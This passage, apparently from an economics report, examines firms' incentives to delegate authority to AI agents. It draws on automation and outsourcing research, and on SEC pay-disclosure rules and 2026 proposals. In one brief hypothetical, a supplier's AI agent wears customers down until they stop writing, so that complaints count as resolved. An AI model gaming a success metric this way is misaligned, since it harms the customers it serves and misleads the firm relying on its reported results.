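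Practice can also make delegation safer. Staff who have worked with an agent for months are more likely to know which tasks it gets wrong, while managers who have never used one have to rely on the supplier's claims. But this benefit comes from using the agent for real work, and an employee who sends 60 repeated questions on the last afternoon of the month to meet a usage target learns very little about the assistant's faults.

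Gong and colleagues recommend that companies monitor what people use AI for, as well as how much they use it, and revise the target as they learn. A company could also let a target expire once most staff have tried the tool. Several large companies have moved away from rankings. The Miami Herald reports that Meta closed a leaderboard tracking the token use of 85,000 employees in the same week that Amazon closed KiroRank. Uber's chief operating officer said the company had found no clear relationship between higher AI spending and successful products.

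Paying managers for results is better than paying them for AI use, if the results account for errors. Suppose the retailer's refund agent saves $20,000 a month in clerks' time, and a separate team rechecks 300 random refunds and finds six wrong payments averaging $40. At that rate, about 240 of the month's 12,000 refunds are wrong, which costs $9,600 and reduces the net saving to $10,400. A bonus based on usage would stay the same whatever the recheck found, but one proportional to net savings would fall by nearly half. The multitask problem remains, because a rare and very expensive failure would probably not turn up among 300 refunds.

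A company that still wants a usage target could count only tasks in which the agent makes a suggestion and an employee records whether it was right. A higher target would then produce more evidence about the agent without giving it more authority. Staff could game this too, by clicking "correct" without reading. The company could catch them by including a few suggestions it knows are wrong, much as Anthropic's researchers did with their paid testers. It could then leave anyone who approves those suggestions out of the count.

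## What earlier automation and outsourcing decisions show

AI usage targets are too new for anyone to have followed their effects for long. Evidence on robots and outsourcing contracts goes back decades and is relevant to two parts of the argument about managers' incentives. It can help show whether firms automated to produce more or to pay less, and whether the savings from handing work over arrived before the costs.

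### Automation aimed at well-paid jobs

Some jobs pay more than their holders could earn elsewhere with the same skills, for example because of a union agreement or because the employer pays extra to keep staff motivated. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that this wage premium gives firms an extra reason to automate these jobs, without a corresponding benefit to the economy as a whole.

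Suppose a worker earns $27 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere, a premium of 35%. A machine can do the same work for $24 an hour. The firm saves $3 an hour by switching, but the worker loses $7. The economy is $4 an hour worse off because it spends $24 on machinery to free labour worth only $20 elsewhere. If the machine cost $18 an hour, the firm would gain $9, more than the worker's $7 loss, and the economy would benefit.

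The argument applies only when the extra pay is a pure premium, not compensation for a drawback of the job. If the job pays $7 extra because it is dangerous, a worker who loses that money also escapes the danger, so automating the job at $24 makes sense for everyone.

Acemoglu and Restrepo could not observe why firms automated, so they looked at who lost pay. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and immigrant status, and estimated how many of each group's tasks automation took over between 1980 and 2016. They based each estimate on the industries the group worked in, its share of the routine jobs in those industries, and how much robots, dedicated machinery and specialised software had reduced workers' share of each industry's income.

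Automation reduced pay most for the better-paid members of exposed groups. For every ten percentage points of tasks lost to automation, wages in the lower part of a group fell by about 16% relative to less exposed groups, while wages between the 70th and 90th percentiles fell by 25% to 30%. This suggests that automation removed jobs that paid a premium as well as reducing demand for the group's labour, since lower demand alone should have reduced everyone's pay by roughly the same percentage. Exposed groups had also moved out of jobs that showed direct signs of a premium, such as low quit rates and large pay cuts after a layoff.

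The effect on productivity depends on the size of the premium and the size of the cost saving. Leaving aside competition between groups for the remaining jobs, the contribution of one group is

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} = s\,\delta\,\big[\,m\pi-(m-1)\,\big]$$

TFP, or total factor productivity, is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. In the formula, $s$ is the group's share of national income, $\delta$ is the share of its tasks that firms automate, $\pi$ is the saving on each automated task, and $m$ is the ratio of pay in the automated jobs to the group's usual pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo use a saving of 30% and an $m$ of 1.35. The first term in the bracket, the gain from the savings, is then 0.405, and the second, the lost pay premiums, is 0.35, so the lost premiums cancel 86% of the gain. At these premiums, automation that saved less than about 26% would make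 the economy less productive.

Their full calculation, which includes competition between groups, gives an offset of 60% to 90%. Cost savings from automation raised American productivity by 3% over the 36 years, but the losses reduced that gain to between 0.3% and 1.3%. Automation also accounted for 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups, including 10 percentage points from the loss of premiums.

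These estimates rest on strong assumptions. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that automation replaced only routine work and that premiums stay fixed when a machine becomes available, though a union might accept lower pay to save its members' jobs. They also had to use a 1977 survey to separate premiums from compensation for bad working conditions. When they adjusted for job quality, the estimated premium fell from 37% to 28%. With a 28% premium, the formula still gives a large offset of 73%.

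The result is limited evidence about managers' incentives, because the firms in the model minimise their costs. A manager who replaces the $27 worker with the $24 machine does what shareholders want, and the worker's loss is an external cost that even a perfectly loyal manager would ignore. In the MIT News article *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers’ wages* (Dizikes, 2026), Acemoglu suggests that many managers might be happy to lose 1% of productivity if profits rose. The article adds that shedding salaries helps firms' short-term numbers. That may be true, but the study did not measure managers' bonuses or time horizons.

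### What firms that bought robots reported

Studies of individual firms give a more flattering account of why they automate. *The Robot Revolution* (Dixon, Hong and Wu, 2021) studies Canadian firms, and *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020), a version for Statistics Canada, gives the figures. Canada makes hardly any robots, so customs records show which firms bought them. Dixon matched these records to tax data on about 169,000 firms and to a workplace survey of nearly 4,000 sites.

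A survey asked workplaces how important various goals were to their strategy. As workplaces acquired more robots, they gave more importance to improving the quality of their products and services. Dixon found no such link for reducing labour costs, and concludes that workplaces acquired robots to improve quality. An early draft of *The Employment Consequences of Robots* also reports no evidence that firms bought robots to get rid of people with high wage premiums.

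The survey is a weak test of that last claim. The analysis compares each workplace with itself over time, so it detects only changes in priorities. A factory that bought robots because it had always rated cutting labour costs as crucial would show no change. Managers may also prefer to tell a government survey that they care about quality. One robot can also serve both goals if it welds more accurately than a person and costs less.

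Among these firms, those that doubled the value of their robots employed about 1% more people but about 5% fewer managers. They also had fewer workers with mid-level skills. Workplaces that adopted robots had 53% as many managers in 2006 as in 2001, compared with 95% at other workplaces. Dixon argues that robots make fewer errors and vary less than people, so firms need fewer managers to watch over production.

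This gives middle managers a reason to delay that is unrelated to bonuses. A production manager who recommends robots may eliminate their own job. The head of customer service at the retailer could face the same problem with a well-tested refund agent, because managing 40 clerks usually brings more status and pay than managing six.

However, managers at the Canadian workplaces had less say after their workplaces adopted robots. The choice of production technology moved up to owners and corporate headquarters, while decisions about training moved down to ordinary employees. If AI agents have the same effect, the incentives of chief executives will matter more and those of department heads less. The effect of agents may differ, though, because headquarters would expect to approve a machine as expensive as a robot, while an agent may come as a new feature in software that the department already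 uses.

### Firms that could not find workers

*Robots and Firm Investment* (Benmelech and Zator, 2023) suggests a different motive for automating, which is difficulty finding suitable workers. In the German survey it used, firms rated how intensively they had adopted automation and digital technology. Firms that had reported trouble finding suitable workers two years earlier scored 10% to 15% of a standard deviation higher. Firms that named high labour costs as a staffing problem did not score higher.

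Technology might cause labour shortages rather than result from them, since a firm with sophisticated machines needs people with rare skills. Benmelech and Zator therefore looked at how many other firms in the same district were short of workers, a number that one firm's choices barely affect. Adoption was again higher where labour was scarce. The relationship was stronger among firms that exported at least a fifth of their output. These firms depend less on local demand, so a local boom probably doesn't explain the relationship.

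Whether scarce labour leads to unfilled posts or high wages depends mainly on how the labour market works. German wage agreements often prevent firms from offering more to attract staff, so posts stay empty. Benmelech and Zator note that the difficulty of finding someone is itself a kind of labour cost, which makes their finding compatible with Acemoglu and Restrepo's claim that firms automate where labour is expensive. The effect on workers differs, however, because a machine that fills an empty post does not take a wage premium away from anyone.

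German firms that used robots grew faster than those that didn't, by about ten percentage points over five years. This doesn't prove that robots create jobs, because a firm with a full order book may both buy robots and hire people, and its competitors may shrink as it grows. Benmelech and Zator compared industries and regions and found that robots reduced employment by about 0.03% a year in the more exposed ones. The effect is small partly because there are so few robots, which account for less than 0.3% of spending on equipment.

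The American and firm-level studies can both be right. Acemoglu and Restrepo cover software and specialised machinery as well as robots, over a much longer period, and count losses wherever they occur. The Canadian and German studies are mostly about what adopting firms wanted and what happened inside them. None of the three includes data on managers' pay, so none can show that bonuses led managers to automate sooner.

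### When shareholders own the competitors too

Shareholders can also want more automation than a single firm's profits would justify. Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues (2026), in *From Shares to Machines*, studied common ownership, in which the same investment funds hold shares in several competing firms. If two firms hire from the same local workforce, each new job at one raises wages at both, and an owner of both firms cares about the combined wage bill.

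Suppose hiring one more person costs a firm $50,000 and raises the pay of 1,000 workers at a rival by $10 each, or $10,000 in total. A firm that ignores its rival would hire the person rather than buy a $53,000 machine. If the firm values each dollar of the rival's profit at 50 cents because its shareholders own part of the rival, the hire effectively costs $55,000, so it would buy the machine.

To test this, Emmens and colleagues used mergers between investment companies. When two of these companies merge, firms that each had one of them as a shareholder come to share an owner, for reasons unrelated to the firms' automation plans. After such an increase in common ownership, firms that competed for the same local workers became 22.7 percentage points more likely to patent an automation technology, a rise of about 53%. Their employment also grew more slowly. Firms that shared owners but hired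 in different places showed no significant change, which makes it less likely that the new owners simply favoured technology.

Patents measure what firms invent, which can differ from the technology they install. Emmens and colleagues also assume, rather than show, that managers take account of their shareholders' other investments. Still, their result suggests a risk in paying executives in shares, a popular remedy that brings their interests closer to those of shareholders. Where those shareholders also own the competing employers, this may lead to more automation at the workers' expense.

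### Quality that a contract cannot specify

Outsourcing is a closer parallel to delegated authority than robots are, because a firm that hires a contractor gives up control over many small decisions. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) explain why outsourcing can save money and still go wrong. They examine whether governments should run services themselves, and apply their analysis mainly to private prisons.

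Suppose a government pays a company a fixed $50m a year to run a prison. The contract can specify the number of guards but not how skilfully they must calm down a fight, so economists call it incomplete. The company could hire less experienced guards without breaking the contract and keep the $1m it saved. The extra violence would do $1.5m of harm to prisoners, staff and the public, but the company would bear little of it.

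In the model, the contractor spends an amount $e$ on finding ways to cut costs. This saves $c(e)$ but does damage $b(e)$ to the quality that the contract leaves out. The contractor's choice and the best choice overall satisfy

$$\text{Contractor: } c'(e)=1 \qquad\qquad \text{Best overall: } c'(e)-b'(e)=1$$

The contractor keeps spending on cost cuts until the last dollar spent saves only one dollar. It would be better to stop earlier, when the last dollar spent still saves one dollar plus the damage it causes.

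A government employee has less incentive than a contractor to cut costs, but also less incentive to improve the service, because the employee gets less of the benefit from a good idea. Hiring a contractor therefore makes more sense when cutting costs does little hidden damage and there is a lot of room for improvement. Collecting rubbish probably fits this description better than running a prison.

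The argument differs slightly from the multitask problem, in which Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher neglects a task that the employer can't measure. The prison company may do damage that everyone can see, such as a riot, but the government can't reclaim the money because the contract doesn't include the relevant standard.

An in-house manager with a bonus for savings is in a similar position to the contractor. The bonus plan may cover cost per request and average waiting time but not how well the refund agent handles an unusual complaint. The manager keeps a much smaller share of the savings, perhaps 1% compared with the contractor's 100%. In the model, this would weaken the incentive a lot, because finding savings takes effort. But removing an approval step can take just an afternoon, so even a 1% share may be enough to motivate the manager to do it.

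The firm's contract with its AI supplier can be incomplete too. Suppose the supplier charges the retailer for each complaint its agent resolves, and the contract counts a complaint as resolved if the customer doesn't write again within three days. An agent that wears customers down until they give up would earn the supplier as much as one that helps them.

### The rewards and costs of outsourcing over time

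Hart and colleagues' argument concerns who bears a cost rather than when it arrives. The evidence on timing comes from companies that outsourced work, and it is clearest on the early reward. *Stock Market Reaction to Information Technology Outsourcing* (Loh and Venkatraman, 1992) examined how share prices responded when companies announced that contractors would take over computing work. The event study covered 58 announcements and removed the effect of movements in the wider market.

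The average gain ranged from 0.08% to 1.78%, depending on the number of days counted. The smallest gain, for the period ending on the day of the announcement, could easily have been chance, but the gains over longer periods were statistically significant. For a company worth $1bn, 1.78% is $17.8m. A chief executive who owned 0.5% of the shares would have gained $89,000 within about a week, before the contractor had done much of the work.

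Investors responded more favourably when the company had high costs or low profits. Such companies may indeed have had the most to gain, but this also meant that managers under the most pressure to show results could expect the largest immediate reward. Hall and Liedtka later linked the same kind of decision to chief executives' pay.

In Loh and Venkatraman's chart, the share price gains appear to last for all 60 trading days shown after the announcement. But that is only about three months, too short to reveal whether a company would miss its computing staff. They acknowledged that outsourcing was then too recent for anyone to evaluate its effects on performance. They assumed that managers had generally weighed the costs and benefits before signing, but the share prices can't confirm this.

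Later research found that managers often misjudge the costs of offshoring. *Uncovering the Hidden Costs of Offshoring* (Larsen, Manning and Pedersen, 2013) used survey data on companies that moved services abroad. Managers made larger errors in estimating costs when the operation or the task was more complex. Experience reduced the errors, and so did planning how the separate parts of the organisation would work together. This fits the idea that some costs come as a surprise, but a mistaken forecast isn't evidence of a bad incentive, because a manager with no bonus could also overlook the cost of coordinating two offices.

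Hidden damage to quality is harder to measure, because companies rarely run the same operation in two ways. *Quality Risk in Offshore Manufacturing* (Gray, Roth and Leiblein, 2011) offers a good comparison, using 30 pairs of drug plants. Each pair belonged to one company, with one plant on the American mainland and the other in Puerto Rico, and the same American regulator inspected both. The Puerto Rican plants had a significantly higher quality risk on average.

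Because the company owned both plants, an incomplete contract with an outside supplier can't explain the difference. Distance from headquarters, or the difficulty of passing on practical knowledge, may matter more. The study measured the risk of poor quality, not harm to patients. It is relevant to AI agents because quality can slip when the people who understand the work are far from where it happens, even if the company keeps ownership and a strict regulator visits.

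Boeing's 787 airliner is a well-known case of a company outsourcing too much. When Boeing launched the aircraft in 2004, it had suppliers design and build most of the large sections. Many suppliers paid for their own development work and expected to earn the money back later, which kept Boeing's early spending down. L. J. Hart-Smith, a Boeing engineer, had warned in 2001 that outsourcing on this scale would save money only if Boeing gave its suppliers extensive technical support.

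Some suppliers struggled, and Boeing had too few of its own people overseeing them. In 2009 it bought a struggling supplier's fuselage factory in South Carolina to take control of the work. The first delivery came in September 2011, more than three years late. Jim Albaugh, then head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business, said that year that the company had spent far more on the recovery than it would have spent by keeping the key technologies closer to home.

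The Boeing 787 followed the pattern of early savings and later costs, but outsourcing was only one cause of its problems. The aircraft used new materials on an unusual scale, and a strike in 2008 also delayed it. Nobody knows how late it would have been if Boeing had built more of it in-house.

The costs of automation can also appear quickly. Dixon mentions that Tesla scaled back the automation in its car factory and brought workers back after too many machines had slowed production of the Model 3. When a factory makes too few cars, the managers who ordered the machines can see the problem within weeks. Whether automation brings early savings and late costs therefore depends on how soon someone can see that the work is going badly, as Catalini and colleagues' model of checking costs also implies.

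### How AI agents differ from contractors

Four differences between contractors and AI agents affect how risky it is to delegate early.

| | Contractor | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the arrangement | Can take months and cost an exit fee | Takes minutes, if staff can do the work |
| Record of what happened | The reports that the contract requires | A log of every action, if the firm keeps one |
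| Paying for damage | The firm can sue the contractor | The firm pays, unless the supplier has accepted liability |
| Spread of mistakes | Mostly one person at a time | Every copy can make the same mistake |

Firms have more reason to try an agent sooner if they can easily switch it off. Suppose bad work costs a firm $1m a month and the firm takes two months to notice. If it then needs a year to leave an outsourcing contract, it loses $14m in total. With an agent that it can switch off at once, it loses $2m. But if the firm has let its staff go and needs six months to hire and train replacements, it loses $8m. Much of the advantage therefore depends on keeping people who can do the work, as Klarna's contractors probably did.

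The incomplete-contract argument is weaker for AI agents because their actions can be logged. A retailer can record every refund its agent pays and the agent's stated reason, whereas a government can't record every conversation between a guard and a prisoner. The retailer could then base the manager's bonus or the supplier's contract terms on quality, for instance by having a separate team score a random sample of refunds. But someone with enough knowledge still has to judge whether the agent's decisions were right, and a retailer without experienced clerks may not be able to do that.

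Liability also differs between contractors and AI agents. A contractor has money and a reputation to lose, so a firm can recover some of its losses or threaten not to renew the contract. An AI agent has neither, so the firm bears the whole loss unless the supplier has agreed to pay for errors. This should make shareholders more careful about agents than about contractors, but a manager who will have left before the loss appears doesn't have the same reason to be careful.

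The way mistakes spread may be the most important difference. Suppose human clerks at the retailer get 1% of refunds wrong, independently of one another. Out of 12,000 refunds a month, they will get about 120 wrong, and nearly always between 90 and 150. At $40 each, these mistakes cost about $4,800 a month. Now suppose an agent makes no mistakes in most months, but each month has a 1% chance of a fault that makes it get every refund wrong. It also averages 120 mistakes a month, but a month with the fault costs the retailer $480,000.

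A manager who hands refunds to this agent has an 89% chance of a whole year without a mistake. During that year, the dashboard would show the agent outperforming any clerk, and random checks would find no mistakes. A firm that starts carefully with human contractors gets a fair picture of their error rate within a few months, but the same period may reveal almost nothing about the most important risk with an agent. One benefit of every copy having the same fault is that correcting it once corrects it in all of them.

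Given these differences, the incomplete-contract argument applies best to AI agents among the earlier findings, because it depends on what the parties can write down and check, not on whether a person or a machine does the work. The argument applies less strongly when firms use their logs, but only if a bonus plan or supplier contract refers to what the logs contain.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's account of which jobs attract automation probably applies to AI agents too. If experienced reviewers earn a premium, a firm saves more by removing them than by removing junior staff, even though the experienced reviewers are best able to catch an agent's errors. Their estimate that automation lost 60% to 90% of its productivity gains doesn't apply, because it depends on modest cost savings. If an agent cut the cost of a task by 80%, the share of gains lost would be about 32% by the same simple formula.

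The robot studies are a poorer guide to how fast firms will delegate to agents, because buying a robot takes money and factory space, and extending an agent's authority may take neither. Labour shortages could still drive delegation, as they drove automation in Germany. A hospital that can't find night staff has a better reason to let an agent handle appointments than one that wants to reduce its wage bill, but the understaffed hospital will also have fewer people to check the agent's work.

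The share-price gains from outsourcing come only from decisions that investors hear about. Companies announce large computing contracts, but they seldom announce that an AI agent has taken over refund approvals from clerks. Investors are more likely to hear about the job cuts that follow, but ordinary layoffs have not usually raised share prices.

Boeing's experience suggests that a firm should keep enough skilled people to judge the work it hands over. Taking work back could be harder from an agent than from a contractor. Boeing could buy its supplier's factory and keep the people who worked there, but a retailer whose agent has done the work for years would have to train a new workforce.

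## Disclosure rules

Companies seldom announce that they have dropped an approval step, so to detect early delegation, investors or regulators would need to know how a company pays the managers who grant authority, what its AI agents may do without approval, what has gone wrong and which jobs have disappeared. American law requires a lot of detail about the pay of a few top executives and much less about the rest.

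### What companies must disclose now

| What outsiders need to know | What federal law requires of listed companies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How managers are paid | The pay of about five top executives, and any pay practices that create a material risk | Most department heads' bonus plans |
| What agents may do unapproved | Material risks, and material changes in financial controls | The limits, and how many actions nobody approves |
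| What has gone wrong | Material cybersecurity incidents | Most mistakes an agent makes within its permissions |
| Which jobs went | Advance notice of large layoffs, and the number of employees once a year | The reason for the cuts, and posts left unfilled |

Most of these duties cover only material information, meaning information a reasonable investor would consider important. If the retailer's 12,000 monthly refunds average $40, its agent handles about $5.8m a year, which hardly matters to investors in a company with billions of dollars in sales. The retailer could let the agent pay every refund without review and not mention this in its annual report. Harm to outsiders matters under these rules mainly when it is likely to hurt the company too.

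The cybersecurity rule requires a company to report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. But the rule is about unauthorised events in a company's systems, and an agent that pays the wrong customers is usually doing something the company authorised it to do. The public knows about the 13-hour interruption involving Amazon's Kiro because four people talked to a newspaper. Road vehicles are an exception, because in 2021 the federal road-safety regulator ordered makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes, whether or not the crashes would matter to investors.

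A 1988 law requires most employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. Employers don't have to say in the notice whether software took over the work. The law doesn't cover a hiring freeze like Klarna's, no matter how many jobs disappear.

### Item 402(s), the rule on pay that creates risk

The federal rule most relevant to the argument about managers' incentives is Item 402(s) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main list of what companies must disclose. It requires a company to discuss its pay policies and practices if they create risks "reasonably likely to have a material adverse effect" on the company. The SEC adopted it in December 2009, after the financial crisis drew attention to bankers' bonuses. The rule covers all employees, so it can apply to a head of customer service whose pay never appears in a proxy statement.

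One of the rule's examples closely matches early delegation to AI agents, though the rule doesn't mention AI. In that example, a company pays a bonus when someone completes a task, although the income and risk from the task last much longer. A bonus for putting an agent to work by December fits if the agent's errors could surface over the next two years. A company would have to consider a bonus plan like the one Starbucks has for its technology staff, which rewards AI adoption. Amazon probably didn't have to consider its leaderboard, because the ranking had no money attached and so wasn't pay.

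The SEC's first draft of the rule was broader, covering pay practices that "may have a material effect" on the company. According to the SEC's *Proxy Disclosure Enhancements* (2009), several companies and lawyers objected that this was too speculative, and the SEC raised the threshold. In the invented example of early delegation, the manager's bonus encourages a decision with a 10% chance of costing the firm $150m. The draft would almost certainly have covered that bonus at a firm for which $150m is material. Whether the final rule covers it is debatable, because the threshold is now "reasonably likely", which SEC guidance elsewhere places between remote and more likely than not. The $100m loss to outsiders doesn't count towards the threshold unless the firm would end up paying for it.

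The higher threshold also lets a company consider controls that offset the risk, which is sensible when the controls work. But a retailer could decide its bonus plan is safe because a clerk approves every refund, even though the clerk has only 48 seconds for each one. Whoever makes the assessment would need to know whether the clerk actually checks the refunds, and pay consultants and lawyers seldom have a reason to ask.

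Companies rarely disclose anything under the rule. Dunshee (2024), in *Enhancing Your Compensation Risk Review*, notes that many companies conclude their pay plans are not reasonably likely to do material harm, and that the risks become more apparent after a scandal. Opponents of the rule had warned the SEC in 2009 to expect boilerplate that gave investors false comfort. When a company discloses nothing, readers can't tell whether it examined its AI targets and found them harmless or never examined them.

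The rule may still do some good inside companies. In *Key Steps for Your Compensation Risk Assessment*, Dunshee (2025) relays a consultancy's advice to review every employee pay plan, including sales commissions, against the company's main business risks. Dunshee recommends documenting the assessment even when it leads to no disclosure, because the company may have to defend its conclusion later. A company that already does this could add AI usage targets to the review with little extra work. The SEC could encourage this without a new rule by publishing guidance that names such targets as an example.

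### The SEC's proposals to cut disclosure

In 2026, besides its plan for half-yearly reports, the SEC made three proposals that would reduce what shareholders can learn or ask about pay and AI.

| Proposed in | Main change | Companies affected | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Much less pay disclosure and no compulsory say-on-pay vote | About 81% of listed companies | Comments closed July 20 |
| September | No federal right to put a proposal on the company's ballot | All listed companies that solicit proxies | Comments closed November 20 |
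| November | Pay details for two executives instead of five or more | All companies covered by the pay rules | Open for comment |

The May proposal would divide listed companies into two tiers. To enter the upper tier, where the full rules would apply, a company would need at least $2bn of shares in public hands for two fiscal years in a row and at least 60 months as a reporting company. Companies in the lower tier would no longer have to give shareholders an advisory "say-on-pay" vote on executives' pay or explain how they set that pay, according to Davis Polk's *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies*. Item 402(s) would also stop applying to them, according to Mondaq's *SEC proposes filer status changes with significant executive compensation disclosure implications*.

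The 81% figure overstates the loss for investors in large companies. The upper tier would include companies in the S&P 500 and S&P 400 indexes and many in the smaller S&P 600, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes*. Long-listed companies such as Amazon, Salesforce and Starbucks would therefore keep their present disclosure duties. Many of the smallest companies already have lighter duties, so large companies that have recently listed would gain the most.

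For example, Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, must give full pay disclosure under the current rules because its revenue is many times the threshold of about $1.25bn for newly listed companies. Under the proposal, it would stay in the lower tier until at least November 2031, whatever its size. It would still have to publish the pay of its chief executive and two other top earners and describe the main terms. But it would not have to explain why its board chose those terms, give investors an assessment of the risks from pay below the top level, or hold a say-on-pay vote.

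This matters beyond Anthropic's shareholders because the company's settings affect how much authority agents receive at other firms. If its executives earned shares according to how many tasks customers' agents complete, as Salesforce's now do, customers would want to know that when Anthropic changed a default. Anthropic could still publish the full details voluntarily. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposal Would Significantly Reduce Executive Pay Disclosure* points out that investors and the firms that advise them on voting may still expect the same transparency. Davis Polk thought the SEC could adopt final rules in late 2026 or early 2027.

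The November proposal would also affect the largest companies, most of which would report on only their chief executive and finance chief. The heads of operations, technology and customer service, who are closer to decisions about agents, would usually no longer appear in the proxy statement. Pearl Meyer's counts of AI metrics would then cover even fewer of the executives close to those decisions. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), a company could voluntarily add other executives to its pay tables without having to discuss the reasons for their pay.

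Some of the November changes would help outsiders. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes a new table that would follow each share or option award from the year of the grant until it vests, lapses or pays out. Investors could see more easily when a chief executive's awards vest, which is when the research on vesting suggests executives are most tempted to cut investment. Another table would count options as earned only when the executive exercises them. Salesforce's award to Marc Benioff would show a value in the year of the grant and nothing earned while the share price stayed below the options' strike price.

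The fate of Item 402(s), the rule on pay that creates risk, is less clear at upper-tier companies. The opening summary of the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) lists areas the agency would simplify, including the discussion of executive pay, pay ratios, comparisons of pay with performance, and perks. It does not mention Item 402(s). The release would also reletter the parts of Item 402, so the old letter doesn't show whether the rule survives. If it does, it will be the main federal rule covering the pay of anyone below the finance chief. Investors can still press for it during the comment period, which ends 60 days after official publication, in January 2027 at the earliest.

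### The SEC's reasons and investors' replies

When it announced the November proposal, the SEC (2026) argued that the pay of the chief executive and finance chief is generally the most material to investors, and that simpler rules would make public markets more attractive to companies. Mike Flood, a senior vice-president at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, says in the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Commends SEC Executive Compensation Rulemaking* (2026) that the current rules often fail to give investors a clear picture.

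Investors partly agree. According to Morrison Foerster, many told the SEC that pay disclosures are repetitive and that they struggle to follow an award from grant to payout, although they supported the current rules more than companies did. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, accused the SEC of obscuring information that matters to shareholders (*NJTODAY.NEWS's Watchdog group says SEC plan would let companies hide executive pay details (2026)*). The new tables could address the complaint about repetition without reducing the number of executives covered. Covering fewer executives may also save companies less than it seems to, since they will probably still have to identify their other top earners and calculate their pay for tax purposes.

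The September proposal concerns Rule 14a-8, which requires a company to put qualifying shareholder proposals on the ballot it sends to all shareholders. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, an American trade union federation, used the rule to propose that Apple and Netflix report on their use of AI. Both proposals failed, with more than a third of the votes at Apple and over 40% at Netflix in favor.

Atkins (2026) argued in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8* that Congress never gave the SEC authority to decide which questions shareholders may vote on. He argued that states would decide instead, and that competing to attract companies would encourage them to adopt sensible rules. That competition could also favour the executives who choose where a company is incorporated. Texas, where Tesla is incorporated, already lets listed companies require a shareholder to hold $1m of stock or 3% of the voting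 shares before making a proposal.

In *Lobby Day*, a set of arguments for investors to use with members of Congress, McRitchie (2026) objects that the SEC counted the costs of shareholder proposals but put no dollar value on their benefits. The SEC estimated savings of $39.6m a year, or about $49,000 per proposal. McRitchie cites Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, who found that passing a governance proposal was associated with an abnormal return of 1.3%, which would be $130m for a company worth $10bn.

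The comparison doesn't transfer easily to AI. The gain applies to proposals that pass and change how a company is governed, whereas the proposals at Apple and Netflix asked for a report and failed. A better argument for keeping the rule is that a board can still learn from a failed proposal that 40% of its voters want certain information. The SOC Investment Group also opposes the change.

A related change could make proposals harder to pass even if a shareholder pays to circulate them. If shareholders return the company's card, managers could cast their votes on questions that the card omits, unless they tick a box to refuse. Atkins describes this as giving shareholders more choice, since they can't refuse at present. McRitchie replies that silence would count as consent. Both descriptions are accurate, but people rarely change a default, so this would probably favour managers.

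### Proposals for more disclosure

Other officials and lawmakers want companies to disclose more. In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report separately on its material effects on internal operations and on customers. The SEC has to respond but doesn't have to follow the advice. Atkins argued that existing rules already require companies to disclose material information and that the agency should resist writing a new rule for each new technology.

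The recommendation would improve how companies describe their use of AI, but not necessarily how they describe the authority they delegate to it. A company could report that it uses AI in customer service and that its audit committee oversees this use, without revealing whether a person approves refunds. Atkins's objection is reasonable for facts that affect the share price, but it doesn't address small decisions that become dangerous only when thousands of firms make them, or losses that fall on outsiders.

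In November 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many positions they had left unfilled, because of AI. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

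The question about unfilled posts would improve on layoff notices by covering hiring freezes, but the word "because" in it is ambiguous. The invented company with 800 job cuts could honestly report 800 if it counted all the cuts it credited to AI, 300 if it counted only those where someone or something took over the work, or 100 if it counted only those where an agent did.

In March 2025 New York State added a checkbox to its layoff notices asking whether automation or other new technology was a reason for the cuts. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that no company had ticked it in almost a year. Perhaps few of the layoffs had much to do with AI, which would fit the suspicion that companies exaggerate its role to investors. But some companies may have chosen not to disclose it, since an employer gains nothing from ticking the box and may attract bad publicity.

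A company has a reason to credit AI for layoffs when it talks to investors and to leave AI out when it reports the layoffs to the state. Regulators could require each layoff notice to include whatever the company has told investors about the same cuts. They could also ask for facts that don't depend on the company's motive, such as which approval steps it removed in the six months before and after a layoff.

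### Evidence that disclosure changes conduct

More disclosure is worth having only if it changes what companies do. The best evidence on whether it does comes from mining. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress required listed mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports. The federal mine-safety regulator already published those records on its website, so researchers could separate the effect of reporting them to investors from the effect of collecting them.

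*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to file reports with the SEC to mines whose owners did not, before and after the law took effect. Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% in the first group relative to the second. Share-price reactions and changes in mutual funds' holdings suggested that investors had become more aware of safety problems, which is a likely reason for the owners' response.

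The mines' output per hour of labour also fell relative to the other group, as one would expect if miners spent more time on precautions. Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on how much output the mines lost for each injury they avoided.

The same trade-off would apply to agents. In the invented example of early delegation, a disclosure rule that led the firm to test for a year would cost $10m in delayed savings and avoid an expected loss of $25m to the firm and outsiders. If the chance of failure were only 1%, the expected loss would be $2.5m, and the same rule would cost more than it saved. A rule that made every company wary of every agent could easily cause a net loss of this kind.

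The study's results could reflect the explosion itself, which may have frightened listed owners more than private ones because a listed company owned the mine. The regulator might also have watched listed owners more closely, but closer scrutiny would tend to raise the number of citations, and citations fell.

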